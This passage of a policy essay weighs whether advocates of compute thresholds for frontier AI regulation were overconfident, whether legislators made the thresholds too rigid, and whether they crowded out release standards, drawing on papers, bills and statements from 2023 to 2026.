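Officials don't need to know a model's training compute to review it this way. They could have examined an efficient Claude model as easily as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. They can also respond to a new danger without waiting for a legislature. But a review shortly before release comes too late to prevent accidents during internal testing, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was still unreleased.

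The main objection to case-by-case review is that nobody outside the process can tell what standard the officials apply. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not releasing it publicly. A company can't plan for a rule it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors equally or overlook a dangerous model. A compute threshold is crude, but a developer can read it before training begins. Case-by-case review also reaches only the models that officials know about, and it can do little once a foreign developer has put a model's parameters online.

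## Whether confidence in thresholds matched the evidence of the time

People who say that AI safety researchers overshot on compute thresholds may mean that researchers believed in thresholds more strongly than the evidence of the time justified (overconfidence), that legislators made thresholds harder to change than researchers had advised (rigidity), or that thresholds drew attention away from better options (diversion). Each charge can be true without the others. For example, a researcher who warned in 2023 that a fixed number would soon be out of date wasn't overconfident, but a legislator may still have ignored the warning.

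To judge whether advocates of thresholds were overconfident, we should compare the confidence they expressed with the evidence available when they wrote. Later events alone can't settle the question. If a forecaster gives rain a 20 per cent chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been the best anyone could make. Similarly, the low training compute of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 doesn't show that proposing a threshold in 2023 was unreasonable.

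### What advocates and critics wrote in 2023 and 2024

Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP only tentatively in their 2023 paper. In an appendix, they wrote that they had no definite recommendation for deciding in advance which models might become dangerous. They gave 10^26 as an example of a simple approach and said its main drawback was that a dangerous model below the threshold would become more likely every year as algorithms improved. They suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as new models did better on standard tests, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

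If Biden's threshold had halved every eight to twelve months, it would have been between 4 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. It would probably have covered many of the Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, along with a growing number of harmless models.

Anderljung and colleagues also warned that someone could download an open-weight model from below the threshold and train it further until it passed. They suggested minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, such a rule could have covered models trained with as little as 10^24, including DeepSeek's V3. None of the American laws adopted the suggestion, and it would have had little force over DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

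Other advocates expected thresholds to become less effective over time. In March 2023 Shavit reported intense disagreement about how long large-scale training would matter, and expected inspectors to compensate for better algorithms by gradually looking for smaller training runs. Sastry and colleagues predicted in February 2024 that progress in hardware and software would erode many compute-based measures. They thought such measures might affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, but not whether it spreads. In August 2024 Heim and Koessler added that regulators might need to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, but could keep or raise it if society gets better at defending itself, since a given capability would then be less dangerous.

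The main critics wrote in the second half of 2024. Hooker published her essay in July. In September, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called 10^26 arbitrary and argued that small models trained on small datasets can also set the frontier. That autumn, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that falling prices force regulators to raise a threshold to spare small companies, but that a higher threshold misses more of the efficient models developers learn to build. He pointed out that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

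| Doubt | Advocates | Critics | Room in the laws and bills of 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms weaken a fixed number | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Hooker, July 2024 | Yes, officials could change the number |
| Nobody knows the right number | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Hooker, July 2024 | Partly, through later changes |
| Thresholds may not last | Shavit, March 2023 | Hooker, July 2024 | Partly, through later changes |
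| Models improve after pre-training | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023, in general terms | Hooker, July 2024, naming inference compute | Fine-tuning in Europe and SB 1047, inference nowhere |

The critics' point about efficiency repeated a warning that advocates had published a year earlier. Some critics also reasoned less carefully. In *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha*, an interview from the venture capital firm a16z, the speaker called a fixed FLOP count "completely flawed" because models would soon match today's 10^26-FLOP models with far less compute. He concluded that the threshold would quickly cover many more companies. Cheaper chips do bring more companies over the threshold, but better algorithms let companies match the same models while staying under it.

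### The doubt that advocates underrated

Advocates did worse on inference. Anderljung and colleagues had noted in 2023 that step-by-step reasoning and tools can make a finished model more capable. Two months before OpenAI announced o1, Hooker warned much more clearly that training compute leaves out improvements made at inference, and that these can dramatically change how risky a model is. The month after her essay, and only weeks before o1 appeared, Heim and Koessler predicted that any change in the link between training compute and risk would be gradual and take an extended period.

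Heim and Koessler had some of the relevant evidence when they made their forecast. They cited a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson when they estimated that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Ord later used the same study, together with a 2021 paper by Jones, to estimate how much training compute inference can replace. Researchers had therefore described the trade-off between training and inference compute before the forecast, and it deserved more weight than Heim and Koessler gave it.

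Heim and Koessler misjudged when the gains from long reasoning would come more than how large they would be, so their mistake was smaller than the timing makes it look. Nobody outside the companies had yet seen a model that gained as much from long reasoning as o1. In one important case, the gain was within the range of 5 to 20, as Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning methods behind GPT-5 gave about a tenfold gain. Heim and Koessler had even suggested that regulators allow for such gains with a safety margin of about a factor of ten, which would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 10^25.

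Transformer's October 2024 defence of thresholds is easier to fault, because OpenAI had already released o1. The article argued that regulators could respond by counting reinforcement learning or even inference compute, or by adding models with similar capabilities. It also recommended setting a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need. The 10^26 threshold fits that description, but most leading models up to GPT-5's release then stayed below it.

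Transformer's central claim, that the best models were those trained with the most compute, rested on outside estimates. *Data-Centric AI Governance* had pointed out a month earlier that most well-known commercial developers don't publish their training compute. Outsiders couldn't check the claim, so Transformer should have been less confident in it.

The clearest case of overconfidence came after the evidence had changed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed using compute thresholds to reach a stable state in which governments could be sure nobody was building an excessively risky frontier system. The proposal assumed that, for years to come, only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. By then o1 was ten months old, and DeepSeek's R1 had nearly matched it using far less training compute than the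 legal thresholds. The assumption about the largest training runs could still be right, but a government watching only those runs could no longer be sure it was seeing every model near the frontier.

### Advice on updating, and what legislators did with it

Officials could change the thresholds in Biden's order and the AI Act without a new law, so these early measures allowed for most of the advice on updating thresholds. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a nine-member board adjust the bill's FLOP thresholds, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. The board would have included people from industry and the open-source community, as well as experts on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

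European legislators did better than the advice when they supported counting compute used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler had wanted to leave it out, partly because the largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14 per cent of the pre-training total. Heim and Koessler also suspected that the drafters had misunderstood the subject, because the Act lists more efficient hardware as a reason to change the threshold. Cheaper computing only changes who can afford a training run of a given size and doesn't make the resulting model more capable.

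Advocates wanted thresholds reviewed often. Sastry and colleagues recommended a review at least every year, and Heim and Koessler recommended one at least every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by 16 per cent in two months and by 65 per cent in a year. With yearly reviews, a threshold meant to mark a fixed capability would then be almost three times too high by the next review.

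In practice, officials have not moved the European threshold, and Biden's order didn't last long enough for them to move the American one.

The criticism that thresholds were too rigid applies best to the later state laws. California, New York and Illinois adopted the 10^26 threshold after o1 and R1 had appeared, and changing it takes new legislation. The states therefore chose a more rigid design than Biden or the EU had, even though the case for flexibility was stronger by then. Their laws also exclude inference compute from the test for coverage, as do all the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compares.

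### Did thresholds crowd out standards for release?

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam accused the safety community of pressing for a FLOP standard instead of developing technical standards for deciding whether a model is ready for release. He made the charge in an exchange with Shavit and Adrien Ecoffet, who, like him, have worked at OpenAI. Shavit, who had designed the 2023 inspection scheme, defended FLOP limits as protection for smaller models.

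Shavit's 2023 design already left consumer hardware alone, because enforcing rules there would have meant watching people's personal computers, which he considered unethical. He also wrote that developers should be free to train many kinds of model and to share them openly. Anderljung and colleagues likewise proposed a threshold of 10^26 partly as a blanket exemption, so that small companies and universities would know the rules didn't apply to them. They expected those developers' models to add very little to the overall risk. The exemption is safe only if that expectation holds, which becomes less certain as methods improve. A lower threshold also exempts fewer developers, which is why David Sacks objects to 10^25.

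Achiam and Shavit were answering different questions. A compute threshold determines which developers have duties, and a release standard sets out what a developer must show before releasing a model. A law can contain both, so Shavit's point doesn't refute Achiam's. Achiam's charge holds only if release standards are missing and work on thresholds is the reason.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that the capability thresholds published by frontier companies still differ substantially, so third parties struggle to check whether a model has crossed one or to compare what different companies require when it does. Anterola and colleagues warn that without common minimum thresholds, companies might compete by weakening their safety measures.

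The evidence that thresholds caused this is much weaker. People who supported compute thresholds were also asking for standards. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers and researchers to invest heavily in risk assessments and model evaluations and to agree on common ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treated limits on risk, capability and compute as tools with different functions that couldn't replace one another. Heim and Koessler wanted capability tests as a second stage. They noted that the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities was only about a year old and that researchers disagreed widely about what an adequate test was.

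Little research went into thresholds, and Heim and Koessler could cite only a handful of papers that proposed them. Thresholds drew a lot of political attention, especially during the fight over SB 1047, though nobody can say how legislators would otherwise have spent that time. Legislators could copy the 10^26 figure from an earlier measure, but they had no existing release standard to work from. Some California legislators still tried to use both a compute threshold and a release standard. According to a California Assembly analysis, a committee version of SB 53 required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety plans and disclose when a model exceeded one.

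Achiam was therefore right about what was missing, but the record doesn't show that the push for a FLOP standard caused the gap. The difficulty of testing for dangerous capabilities explains it at least as well.

### Was compute chosen because it was easy to measure?

Advocates openly said that they valued compute partly because it was measurable. Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute, five of which are practical, such as how cheaply developers can calculate it. Only the sixth, its link to capability and risk, concerns danger, and they call it the most important and perhaps the most controversial. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds in general as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

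The charge is therefore largely accurate as history, though ease of measurement would not have been enough without the evidence from scaling laws. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the alternatives were. Transformer's reply was that a rough test is better than none, and that a fast-moving industry sometimes calls for a fudge. But by August 2024 researchers had also suggested a threshold that falls by formula, one tied to the largest model so far, and Hooker's yearly index. All of these were rough too, and all of them would have moved. Legislators were choosing between a fixed rough test and a moving one, and the reply gives no reason to prefer the fixed one. (Transformer itself expected the threshold to rise over time.)

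A first filter is also only as useful as the tests that follow it. If each company sets its own capability thresholds, outsiders can't compare the results of the tests that a compute threshold triggers. Achiam's complaint therefore has force even for someone who accepts a crude filter.

### Who changed their minds

Ord's first version shows that critics of thresholds could also overstate their case. He urged people in AI governance to re-examine their whole list of ideas, and he described the era of rapidly growing pre-training as coming to a close, though he allowed that growth might only have slowed. He softened his case against thresholds during 2025. In November 2026 Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes, roughly 50 times the estimate for GPT-4.

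Dean Ball's position changed less. In 2024 he called the threshold in Biden's order a plausible first draft, good enough to get a few large companies talking to the government, but he doubted it could support lasting regulation. The following year he helped develop an alternative that would regulate companies instead of models. Sastry and colleagues had also doubted that compute-based rules would last, so the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about whether a temporary rule was worth having.

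Anthropic's move in June 2026 from supporting a threshold of 10^26 to recommending 10^25 carries more weight, because the company knows how much compute its own models took. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the position in December, saying that training compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect because much recent progress came from better algorithms. According to IT之家, he expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

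McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Until he disclosed it, legislators had only outside estimates suggesting that leading models were falling below 10^26. The researchers of 2023 and 2024 can't be blamed for lacking those figures, although they had predicted the problem. Anthropic still wants a compute threshold, but one a tenth as high. Nearly three years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold that would fall according to a formula.
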